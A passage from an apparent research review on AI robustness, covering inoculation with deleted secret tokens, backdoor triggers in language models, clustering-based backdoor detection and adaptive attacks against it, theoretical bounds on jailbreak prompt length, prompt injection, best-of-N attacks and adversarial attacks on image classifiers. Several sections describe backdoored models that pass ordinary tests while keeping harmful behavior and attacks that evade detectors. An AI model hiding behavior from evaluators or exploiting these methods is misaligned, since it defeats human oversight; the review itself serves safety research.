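Africa and Holmes went further by using a signal that the deployed model can't receive. They taught the model a new token that stands for the bad behavior, used it as the inoculation instruction, and deleted it before deployment. They compared this with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method without a password. When Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, typing the English instruction made 32% of its answers misaligned under the older method and 0.1% under the new one. They also tried 21 typed prompts, including translations, malicious personas and look-alikes of the deleted token. For sports and financial advice, no prompt raised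 the danger score (0 to 1) more than 0.02 above the original model's. The new method worked less well for some other behaviors and failed to contain sycophancy and harassment.

An attacker with access to the weights then used gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts a prompt to make the bad behavior more likely. The search failed on Qwen. On OLMo-3.1-32B it brought back about half as much of the behavior as it did in a comparison model with an English instruction, and on Gemma-4-31B it brought back nearly as much. All three models had resisted the typed prompts on sports and financial advice, so those results did not predict which would resist the search.

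This attacker is stronger than an ordinary user of a hosted model. The successful prompts were highly irregular or asked directly for bad advice, so a filter might catch them. But the attack confirms that the behavior was still in the weights of at least two of the models. Africa and Holmes describe the method as hiding harmful behavior rather than deleting it.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching a model the meaning of a new token before training it on risky advice. The researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" context. After the risky-advice training, the model gave misaligned answers to similar questions 21% of the time without the token, compared with 49% for a model that had skipped the earlier training. Prompts resembling those in the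 risky-advice training increased misalignment again, even without the token. The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a conditioned behavior that an attacker trains into a model and ties to a secret trigger. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model learns to answer factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever a certain two-word phrase comes first. With the phrase, it accepts the wrong suggestion almost every time. Without it, the model's accuracy remains about 88%, the same as before, so a tester who doesn't know the phrase would notice nothing unusual.

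Hidden triggers can switch a model's behavior very precisely, which benefits an attacker who plants them. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), backdoors with triggers of two or more words activated on over 94% of the prompts that contained the trigger and on at most 0.3% of 5,000 ordinary queries.

Sharper conditioning makes a model look safer in ordinary tests because it moves failures out of the inputs that testers sample. Suppose a model misbehaves on 90% of prompts with a trigger and 2% of prompts without it. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would find about 20 failures. If more training changes the rates to 99% and 0.01%, the same test will probably find none. The Bhattacharyya distance between the two conditions also rises, from 0.80 to 2.21, so both the test result and the separation score improve even though the backdoor has become more reliable.

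In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that survived several standard safety training methods, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). One of these methods was adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. In some cases, models trained this way learned to recognize their triggers more exactly, and then appeared safer in evaluations while keeping the harmful behavior.

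Harmless data can also strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them still answered Michael in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

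Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a small regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with speaking German. Training favors the task, because it is the larger feature. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the full trait, is

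L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN)),

where P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The factor q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. The formula doesn't cover everything, since a large enough number of poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

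The effect was weaker for harmful behavior. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B under an inoculation prompt on examples of gaming a grading script, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned. When clean examples made up 80% of the training set, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was 4.5% under a normal prompt. A prompt that merely resembled the inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.0% in the untrained model.

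The secret-token model's training data contain a similar contrast between tokens, which may have strengthened its harmful mode as well as its safe ones.

### Detecting backdoors by clustering

Researchers who look for backdoors treat separation as a warning sign. In activation clustering, an early method for classifiers, they sort the representations of all training examples with the same label into two groups. For example, an attacker might add a small mark to pictures of dogs and label them as cats. The network learns to recognize the real cats by their features and the altered dogs by the mark, so the altered pictures should form a separate cluster. This expectation is called the latent separability assumption.

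Some backdoor defenses assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in a model's latent space. Qi, Xie and colleagues tested this assumption on image classifiers in *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022), published in 2023 as *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The assumption held for a wide range of existing attacks. But the researchers then designed adaptive attacks that reduced the separation while keeping a high success rate, and defenses that relied on clustering did poorly against them. A distinct cluster can therefore help a defender find a backdoor, but the absence of one doesn't show that a model is clean. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues more generally that detecting poisoned examples is not a well-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack.

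Later work on language models has found that poisoned examples form clusters in many cases. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) examines a poisoned Qwen2.5-7B and finds that inputs with triggers lie outside the normal data and converge in the final layer. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the text of responses instead, and finds that poisoned responses cluster tightly because they resemble one another, while clean ones are more varied. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces bad outputs back to training examples through the model's representations. Its method found poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision in a test that used a fixed attack with one known trigger. By contrast, *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reports an attack on speech models in which the poisoned examples formed no apparent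 cluster.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) notes that defenses still rest on different assumptions, including that representations are separable. A more unified method may be possible. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), a sparse autoencoder broke representations into simpler features, and a classifier trained on the features of one backdoor also detected backdoors with other behaviors and in other models. Such a detector would still need to be tested against adaptive attacks like those Qi, Xie and colleagues used against clustering.

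## What theory says about margins and worst-case behavior

Wider separation would not necessarily have protected the models that leaked. A wide enough gap of one kind provably rules out a successful attack, but the proof also requires a limit on how sharply the model's output responds to changes in its input. Separation scores don't include such a limit, and without one, well-separated data can still produce fragile classifiers. In one theory of language models, an attacker can bring out a harmful behavior more easily when it is more distinct.

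### When a margin is a guarantee

Suppose a model chooses between answering and refusing, and its logit for refusing is higher by m. To change the decision, an attacker must bring this difference down to zero. How far the input has to move depends on the Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the difference can change per unit of change in the input. An input change of size d lowers the difference by at most L × d, so the decision can't flip if d is smaller than

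safe radius = m / L.

With a margin of 10, the safe radius is 5 if L is 2, but only 0.01 if L is 1,000. The guarantee covers every input within that radius, including untested ones. L only has to hold throughout the region around the input.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, apply a version of this guarantee to image classifiers and credit it to Tsuzuku and colleagues. They build networks whose logit vector can move no farther than the input does. The difference between two logits can move up to √2 times as far as the input, because one may rise while the other falls, so a margin of 1 gives a safe radius of about 0.71. Counting the test images with large enough margins then gives a lower limit on accuracy under any attack of a given size.

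Measuring a margin gives m but not L. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten makes both m and L ten times as large, so the safe radius stays the same. A silhouette score doesn't even give m, because it is an average over a sample and the guarantee uses the margin at one particular input. We therefore can't convert the secret-token model's 0.131 into a safe radius.

L is especially hard to bound for transformers, the networks behind most language models. Their standard attention operation, which combines information from different parts of a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) modified the design and restricted the weights to make an upper bound on L calculable. With a bound below 10, a model with 145 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 21.2% of the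 time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Loosening the restrictions enough to match the ordinary model raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴, at which a margin of 10 would guarantee a safe radius of 10⁻²⁶³.

The true constant is probably far smaller. The researchers combined separate bounds for each component, as if every layer could amplify a change as much as possible at once. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the restricted model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. But using a smaller constant in a guarantee requires proving it, and computing the exact value is intractable for large networks.

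Newhouse and colleagues also compared two small image classifiers, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8, that were both about 45% accurate on ordinary images. The network with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as attacks grew larger, even though it gave the correct class a lower average probability on ordinary images, so higher confidence on those images did not indicate greater robustness in this comparison.

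### Separated data and fragile networks

The gap between classes can also be a property of the data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In four common datasets, the closest pair of training images from different classes was much farther apart than the size of the attacks that researchers usually test:

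| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues prove that when data are r-separated, meaning the classes are at least 2r apart, there is always a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It assigns each image to the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, the image is still closest to its own class. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. L is known for this classifier because an image's distance to a class can't change by more than the image moves.

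However, this classifier needs the distance to every possible image of a class, and researchers only have samples. Ordinary training doesn't produce anything like it. Networks trained for robustness responded more smoothly to small changes, but they performed much worse on new images than on their training images. The smallest gap between any two examples is a far stricter measure than an average silhouette, but even a large gap therefore shows only that a robust classifier is possible.

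Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that training can miss a robust solution even when the data are well separated. They study points in d dimensions that form round clusters with nearly perpendicular centers, about √d apart. An attacker could fool some two-layer networks on these data only by changing an input by about that distance. But an idealized form of gradient descent, the standard training method, leads to a network that classifies new points correctly yet can be fooled by a much smaller change. This change depends only on how the data are distributed, so it works on many inputs and against other networks trained on the same kind of data.

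Training in this setting favors a different kind of large margin. Its goal is small weights that still give every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) finds that this goal and robustness "do not align, and can even contradict each other." *Feature Averaging* (2024) estimates that, on data with k clusters, the trained network is less robust than the best available one by a factor proportional to √k, so going from 4 clusters to 400 would make that factor ten times as large. The more robust network uses a separate neuron for each cluster.

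These proofs cover small networks and artificial data, and their results can depend on details of the network's design. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that replacing the activation function can make the same kind of training favor robust networks.

Lack of data is another obstacle to robustness. Prach and Lampert prove this in their "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of training examples, they construct a family of two-class problems. Every problem has a perfectly robust classifier, and a simple algorithm can find one that is perfectly accurate on unperturbed inputs. But any learning algorithm averages below 51% accuracy under attack across the family, barely better than guessing.

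Each input in the construction is a row of coordinates set at random to +1 or −1, followed by a tiny coordinate that is +δ for one class and −δ for the other. A classifier that reads only the sign of the tiny coordinate never makes a mistake on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can erase that coordinate with a change of size δ. A robust classifier has to use the large coordinates instead, and the rule that links them to the class is an arbitrary table with one entry for every combination. For 1,000 training examples, the construction has 16 large coordinates, which gives 65,536 combinations. The examples reveal at most about 1.5% of the table, so the learner has to guess the rest.

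The theorem averages over every possible table, including those with no pattern, but real images have patterns that a network can learn. The number of coordinates also increases with the number of examples, so the result leaves open whether more data would help on a fixed problem. Prach and Lampert prove that enough data will produce a robust classifier if one exists and the inputs are bounded, though the amount of data their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

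The construction also shows that separation does not imply robustness. A classifier could multiply the tiny coordinate by a million and use the result as its logit difference. Its margins would look very large, and the outputs for each class would fall on a single point, so the silhouette score and AUROC would both be 1. But a change to that coordinate slightly larger than δ would be enough to flip the decision.

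### When a distinct behavior helps the attacker

An attacker who wants forbidden text from a language model doesn't need to keep changes small, and can simply write a longer prompt. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyze this kind of attack in a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text,

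P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is ill-behaved and P₊ is well-behaved. The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved source before anyone enters a prompt. Each sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the average score of the ill-behaved source never rises above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

The distinguishability β describes how quickly text from the ill-behaved source can be identified as coming from that source. Each sentence in such text has a log-probability difference, which is the natural logarithm of its probability under P₋ minus that of its probability under P₊. The sources are β-distinguishable if the average difference stays above β however long the text gets.

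A prompt changes the weights of the two sources by Bayes' rule:

odds of P₋ after the prompt = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt).

Each sentence from the ill-behaved source therefore adds at least β to the log odds, on average. If α is one in a million, the log odds start at −13.8, and reaching even odds takes about 13.8/β sentences. An attacker therefore has to write less when the harmful behavior is more distinct, about 14 sentences if β is 1 but only 3 if β is 5.

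Even odds would still leave the model behaving well half the time. The first theorem of Wolf and colleagues guarantees that some prompt will push the model's average behavior score below γ + ε, for any positive ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

With α at one in a million and ε at 0.1, the sum in the second set of parentheses is 17.5, so the guaranteed length is 18 sentences if β is 1 and 4 if β is 5. Shorter prompts may also work. Making the harmful source a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to the guaranteed length.

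Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defenses. If the operator begins with an instruction to behave well, the length of the prompt the attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of that instruction. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the well-behaved source, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. If the system generates n answers and shows only the best, the bound grows by (log n)/β. Choosing from 100 answers would add less than one sentence to the bound if β is 5.

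The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract an ill-behaved source from it, so they used a copy fine-tuned to express disagreeable attitudes as a stand-in. They estimated a β of about 20 by comparing the two models. When they fed the copy's text to the ordinary chat model, its behavior deteriorated within a few sentences, close to the three they calculated from its measured response. Because the tests covered only expressed attitudes, they don't show that three sentences would be enough to extract dangerous instructions such as a weapon recipe.

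In the same kind of test, β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the version without safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behavior rarer but also more distinct. Suppose β started at 1 and training multiplied it by five while reducing α from one in a hundred to one in a million. The number of sentences needed for even odds would fall from 4.6 to 2.8. The trained model would misbehave far less often in ordinary use, but a shorter prompt could make it do so.

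### Limits of the mixture argument

The mixture itself is a weak assumption, since anyone can split a model's text into parts, for instance by the source of the training data. It is much harder to show that one part stays ill-behaved under every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. To support this stronger assumption, Wolf and colleagues report that representations of positive and negative statements form clusters in Llama models. Si and colleagues took a similar pattern as evidence of robustness, but Wolf and colleagues use it to support an assumption under which the model is vulnerable. Clusters in a sample aren't enough to determine which interpretation is right.

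An attack's success depends largely on whether its text is improbable under the well-behaved source. Hostile messages may not be, because real users send them and safety training often pairs them with good answers. If both sources give a hostile message the same probability, it doesn't change the odds between them. The secret-token model was trained on the same risky prompts in all three modes, so a risky prompt alone may be weak evidence of which mode should follow. Text that resembles the harmful mode's answers would probably shift the odds more.

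The evidence also has to keep accumulating. If each sentence adds 1 to the log odds, an attacker needs about 14 sentences to overcome odds of a million to one. If the first sentence adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, the attacker needs about 560,000. Wolf and colleagues show that some versions of their result survive when β shrinks as the prompt grows, but the required prompt length can then be very different.

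A prompt must also fit in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This limit offers little protection if β is large, because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as α shrinks. Even if α were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, an attacker would need only about 230 sentences for even odds if β were 1. A short window helps more when the behaviors are hard to tell apart. If α is one in a million and β is 0.001, an attacker would need 13,800 sentences.

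The theorem guarantees nothing if α is exactly zero. A language model's final step normally gives every token a probability above zero, so no text is strictly impossible. But the attack also requires a harmful behavior that prompts can make more likely. A program that picked every word at random would occasionally write something harmful, and no prompt could make it do so more often.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that common training methods make harmful answers less likely without reducing their probability to zero, so a filter with a limited number of queries to the model will let some through. This holds only if the filter must choose one of the model's answers, since a filter that can substitute a fixed refusal could stop them all. Even then, the remaining risk may be negligible. When 10% of the answers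 to a prompt are harmful and the filter draws 16, the chance that all 16 are harmful is 10⁻¹⁶.

In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, the measured harm leveled off much higher. For the largest model, with 120 billion parameters, the harm rate under the simplest filter fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. But they judged harm by keywords and patterns, and the filter used a similar method to choose among answers. Errors in either could produce a plateau, so this one isn't good evidence of a theoretical floor.

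The basic prediction, that more bad text produces more bad behavior, also holds in a toy model. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) describes a transformer fine-tuned to predict points on a curve but cap its answers at a threshold. It became more likely to exceed the threshold as its prompt included more uncapped examples. The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but the result doesn't test the theory's formula.

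Finally, the margin that Si and colleagues measured compares first-token logits under different secret tokens, while β depends on the probabilities of text that an attacker could write. A model could begin its answers very differently under two secret tokens and still assign any typed message the same probability under both, which would give it a large margin and a β near zero. The theory therefore doesn't show that raising the margin makes a model weaker.

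A switchable model would at least make β easier to estimate, because its harmful mode can serve as the ill-behaved source. Researchers could have that mode write text, then compare each sentence's probability under the harmful and constructive tokens.

### Instructions and data in one space

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as if they came from its operator. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) examines whether training can ever rule this out. The question matters for conditioned behaviors because the conditioning signal and the user's text usually pass through the same network.

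Semantic-Faithful Control is the requirement that a model's decisions, such as whether to refuse or use a tool, may depend on what untrusted text means but not on how its author encoded it. For example, if a model refuses a request in plain English, it should also refuse the same request written in a simple code.

The theorem applies to networks that process trusted and untrusted text in the same space of representations and base their control decisions on the result. It also assumes that the network attaches no label of origin that users can't forge. Under these conditions, the argument runs as follows:

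1. If the representations of trusted and untrusted text overlap, even the best possible classifier will sometimes mistake one for the other. When both are equally common, its error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A distance of 0.98 gives an error rate of 1%.
2. Untrusted text influences the control decisions, because a model that ignored it couldn't answer the user.
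3. A request has a practically unlimited number of encodings, and training covers only some of them. Correct decisions on those don't guarantee correct decisions on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a network can guarantee the requirement, and they sometimes say more strongly that perfect prevention is impossible. Their argument supports only the narrower conclusion that good behavior on training examples can't provide the guarantee, not that every such network must fail. A network that refused every request would meet the requirement, and some useful networks might too, though finite testing would not prove that they do.

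The overlap in the first step is also partly an assumption. Identical words have identical vectors at the input, whoever wrote them, but later layers can use context to tell them apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maximum mean discrepancy between system prompts and user messages, a measure of how much they differ, rose from 0.61 at the input to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. The researchers take this as a sign that the two never fully separate, but this measure can be small even for distributions that don't overlap at all. They also tried five injection techniques on this model and on Mistral 7B. Both models refused the harmful requests every time, although the wording of their answers changed.

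Their version of the distance for adversarial text is more useful for judging separation scores. It is the smallest distance an attacker can achieve within a given budget. Suppose the distance is 0.98 for ordinary messages, but an attacker can write messages that reduce it to 0.4. The error rate would rise from 1% to 30%, and a score computed from ordinary messages would not show the increase.

The theorem doesn't cover systems that enforce the separation by design, such as networks with separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, or systems where an external program makes the control decisions. Conditioning signals that users can't type, such as the artificial vectors of Peng and colleagues, partly enforce the separation. Users can't forge the signal, but their text still enters the same computation and may produce the behavior by another route.

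### What could replace the safe radius for text

The safe radius requires a way to measure distance between inputs, and text has no natural one. Models convert each token into a vector, and the vectors can be used to measure how far replacing a token shifts a prompt, but only certain distances are possible. If the two closest tokens have vectors 0.5 apart, a safe radius of 0.01 doesn't cover a single replacement. Distance is also a poor guide to meaning. Adding the single word "not" reverses a request, and translating a request into French preserves its meaning even though nearly every word changes.

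One replacement is to count edits in the prompt. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) describes a method by Kumar and colleagues that deletes tokens from a prompt, checks each shortened version, and treats the original as harmful if any version fails the check. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the shortened versions will be the request itself, so the attack fails if the checker recognizes that request. This takes at most 21 checks. If the attacker could insert 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token request, an exhaustive search would involve more than 10²² combinations. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request.

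Su and colleagues themselves limit how far an attacker can move the model's probabilities over possible answers. The attacker may change the phrasing of a request but not its subject. They prove that an attacker who can move the probabilities by a distance ε succeeds with a probability of at least

1 − C × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))),

where n is the number of possible answers and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value of a rises with the number of harmful answers, and C measures how strongly training concentrates the model in the region beyond the attacker's reach. If Φ comes to 0.95 and C is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 95% of the time. If C is 20, the lower limit is zero and the theorem guarantees the attacker nothing. Whether safety training achieves that kind of concentration is exactly what a defender needs to know. A limit on ε has the same problem, because finding out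 how far a prompt can move the answers requires attacking the model.

The most practical replacement for a safe radius is the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding. At 0.001% per attempt, the attacker needs about 69,300. Unlike a safe radius, a budget measured this way is only an upper limit on the protection, because a better attacker may need fewer attempts.

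*Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses this approach to compare models under best-of-N attacks, in which an attacker submits many variations of a request and needs only one to work. With around 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on most of 400 harmful prompts. The hardest prompts largely determined how the success rate changed at high numbers of attempts, so a different set of 400 might give a different curve. The results also depended on which automated judge scored the answers. When people checked a sample of answers from a small Qwen model, only 14% of the successes reported by one judge were actually harmful, compared with 79% for another.

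## Experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers are the easiest real networks to check these theories on. The threat model can set an exact limit on how much each pixel may change, and an attacker who has the network's weights can calculate which small changes do the most damage. Researchers can therefore measure separation, input margins and attack success on the same network.

Some networks with nearly perfect clusters have misclassified every attacked image. Logit margins have better predicted which images are vulnerable, but mainly in networks trained to resist attack. Researchers also had to attack those networks to learn how the margins related to vulnerability.

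### Neural collapse

A classifier can keep lowering its loss long after it labels every training image correctly, because it can still become more confident. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures, seven datasets and a range of learning rates, and examined the representations in the last layer before the output. They found a pattern that they named neural collapse:

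1. The representations of all the training images in a class converge on one point, the class average.
2. The class averages become equally far from their common center and spread out as widely as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages is −1/(C − 1), so ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
3. The weights of the output layer line up with the class averages, and the network in effect picks the class with the nearest average.

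Full collapse would give every training image a silhouette of 1, so it is the most favorable case for the claim that separation brings robustness.

Papyan and colleagues claimed "better robustness" as one of its benefits. For each of 21 combinations of dataset and architecture, they attacked 100 test images by searching for the smallest change that alters the network's decision, then divided the size of that change by the size of the image. This ratio rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with essentially no training errors and the last epoch. Since the mean is almost ten times the median, a few combinations must account for most of the gain. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of tighter clusters from other effects of longer training.

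Later work made the pattern look less useful. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not appear on test images, and concludes that it mainly results from how networks fit their training data. According to *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023), the margin between classes grows throughout the late phase of training. If that growth produced robustness, networks trained to the end of the phase should be hard to attack.

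### Attacked images move to another cluster

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested such networks in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. They trained VGG11 and ResNet18 networks for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The attacker knew the weights and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the full brightness range, too little for a person to notice.

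After standard training, the training images formed the expected tight clusters, and random noise barely disturbed them. But deliberate attacks of a similar size reduced accuracy to 0%, and attacks aimed at a particular wrong class succeeded every time.

The attacks moved the images' representations almost exactly to other classes' clusters, a shift Su and colleagues call "cluster leaping". If an attack made the network label a group of images as cats, their average representation pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for real cat images. The new clusters were looser than the originals, and their averages varied in length.

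The Safety Alignment Margin could miss this kind of failure. A score built the same way would group the attacked images by the labels the network gave them, and those groups could still form separate clusters even if every label was wrong.

Su and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. These networks classified all their training images correctly, with or without an attack. Both kinds of image showed neural collapse, and their clusters formed around the same points. But on attacked test images, accuracy was below 40% and the pattern broke down.

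The researchers compared this with TRADES, a method that trains on ordinary images and penalizes the network if a small change to an image alters its predictions. The TRADES networks fit the training data just as well but were, by the researchers' measures, roughly ten times further from full collapse.

| Training method | Tight clusters of ordinary training images | Tight clusters of attacked training images | Accuracy on attacked test images |
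|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | No | 0% |
| Adversarial training | Yes | Yes | Under 40% |
| TRADES | No | No | Under 40% |

Tight clustering is not sufficient for robustness, because the standard networks had it and failed completely. It isn't necessary either, because the TRADES networks were partly robust without it. Accurate classification still requires some separation, because the output layer divides the classes with flat boundaries and most images' representations must fall on the correct sides.

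The researchers also found an apparent exception in the early layers of the standard networks, where attacked images still clustered with their true classes. A simple classifier that picked the nearest class average in those layers labeled about 40% of the attacked images correctly. However, the attacks targeted the network's final output. An attack aimed at the early-layer classifier might well succeed more often, so the 40% does not measure that classifier's robustness.

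Researchers have continued to look for a geometry that makes networks robust. *3D-ANC* (2025) tries to make the recognition of three-dimensional shapes robust by spreading the classes at equal angles. *CCAR* (2026) argues that neural collapse produces the wrong arrangement because it involves every dimension of the representation. Its method confines information to separate blocks of dimensions, which is supposed to leave nearly empty regions that absorb an attacker's changes. Su and colleagues' results don't rule out that a special arrangement, or the training needed to produce it, could help, but they do mean that robustness has to be tested by attacking the network.

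### When logit margins identify fragile images

An average separation score hides differences between images, but each image's logit margin can be informative if the network is margin-consistent, which means that its logit margins and input margins rank images in the same order. A detector that flags images with small logit margins as fragile needs this condition. Suppose an attacker can flip the network's decision on image A by changing each pixel by 2 brightness levels, while image B takes 10, but A has the larger logit margin. If a fragile image is one that takes 8 levels or fewer, any cutoff that flags A will wrongly flag B too. If the two rankings agree, a cutoff at the largest logit margin among the fragile images flags all of them and no others.

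Ngnawé and colleagues tested how closely real networks meet the condition, using 32 networks trained to resist attack, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. They estimated input margins by attacking all 10,000 test images in each dataset, with no limit on the size of the change, and recording the smallest change that worked. They then compared the two margins' rankings of the images using Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

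In 30 of the networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.86. At 0.86, the margins rank about 93% of pairs in the same order. The logit margin also predicted which images an attack of 8/255 could flip, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98. These results are the best evidence that a margin measured on ordinary inputs can indicate robustness.

The other two networks had τ values of 0.28 and 0.43. To catch 95% of the fragile images in either one, a detector would also have to flag about 83% of the robust ones. For the other 30 networks, that figure was between 12% and 33%.

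Both exceptions came from methods designed to enlarge input margins. Ngnawé and colleagues do not give a cause, and the evidence is mixed on whether training for a large margin made the logit margin a worse indicator. A version of the weaker network trained against a different kind of attack, limited by total change instead of change per pixel, had a τ of 0.66. On the other hand, a method intended to reduce excessive margins produced one of the highest values, 0.85. This matters in practice because developers still train for margins. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) uses larger logit margins as a training goal, on the premise that they are a sign of more robust predictions.

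Margin consistency ranks images within one network, and a network with a high τ can still be fragile. One CIFAR-100 network had a τ of 0.83 but only 19% accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 network with a τ of 0.43 had 64% accuracy under attack, among the highest in the study.

The margins don't share a common scale across networks either. The cutoff that caught 95% of fragile images was 1.20 in one CIFAR-10 network and 11.04 in another, so a logit margin of 5 would count as robust in the first and fragile in the second. Finding the right cutoff requires attacking some of the images. After attacking 300 randomly chosen images, the researchers could usually estimate a network's accuracy under attack on the whole test set to within about 2 percentage points. The method worked badly for the two exceptions.

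Attack results also partly corrected the exceptions. Ngnawé and colleagues used attacks to estimate the input margins of 5,000 images, then trained a small additional network on those images to predict input margins from representations. Its predictions raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62, so the representations evidently contained information about fragility that the logit margins did not capture.

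These findings apply to networks trained to resist attack. In ordinary networks, nearly every image is close to a decision boundary, so a ranking has little to distinguish. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to images of lung tissue, notes the same restriction.

Neural collapse could even remove the signal. If all images in a class had the same representation, as a perfect silhouette would require, they would have the same logit margin, and the margin could not rank them. Ngnawé and colleagues point out that real networks never collapse completely, and that the remaining deviations from the class average contain the information about fragility.

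### Small shifts in the inputs

A robustness measurement also may not hold for images that differ only slightly from the test images. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) attacked an adversarially trained network that recognizes handwritten digits. Their attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on the original test images.

The researchers then reduced the contrast of the images to 70%. The network still classified 98.4% of them correctly, but attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time. Attacks still succeeded 82.5% of the time when the researchers reduced the permitted change in proportion to the contrast. When they also brightened the images slightly, the success rate rose to 99.95% under either limit.

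Zhang and colleagues checked whether the network's representations could be used to detect vulnerability to attack. For each test image, they measured the average distance to the five closest training images. In the original test sets, images farther from the training data were generally easier to attack. But lowering the contrast barely changed the distances, even though it made most of the images vulnerable.

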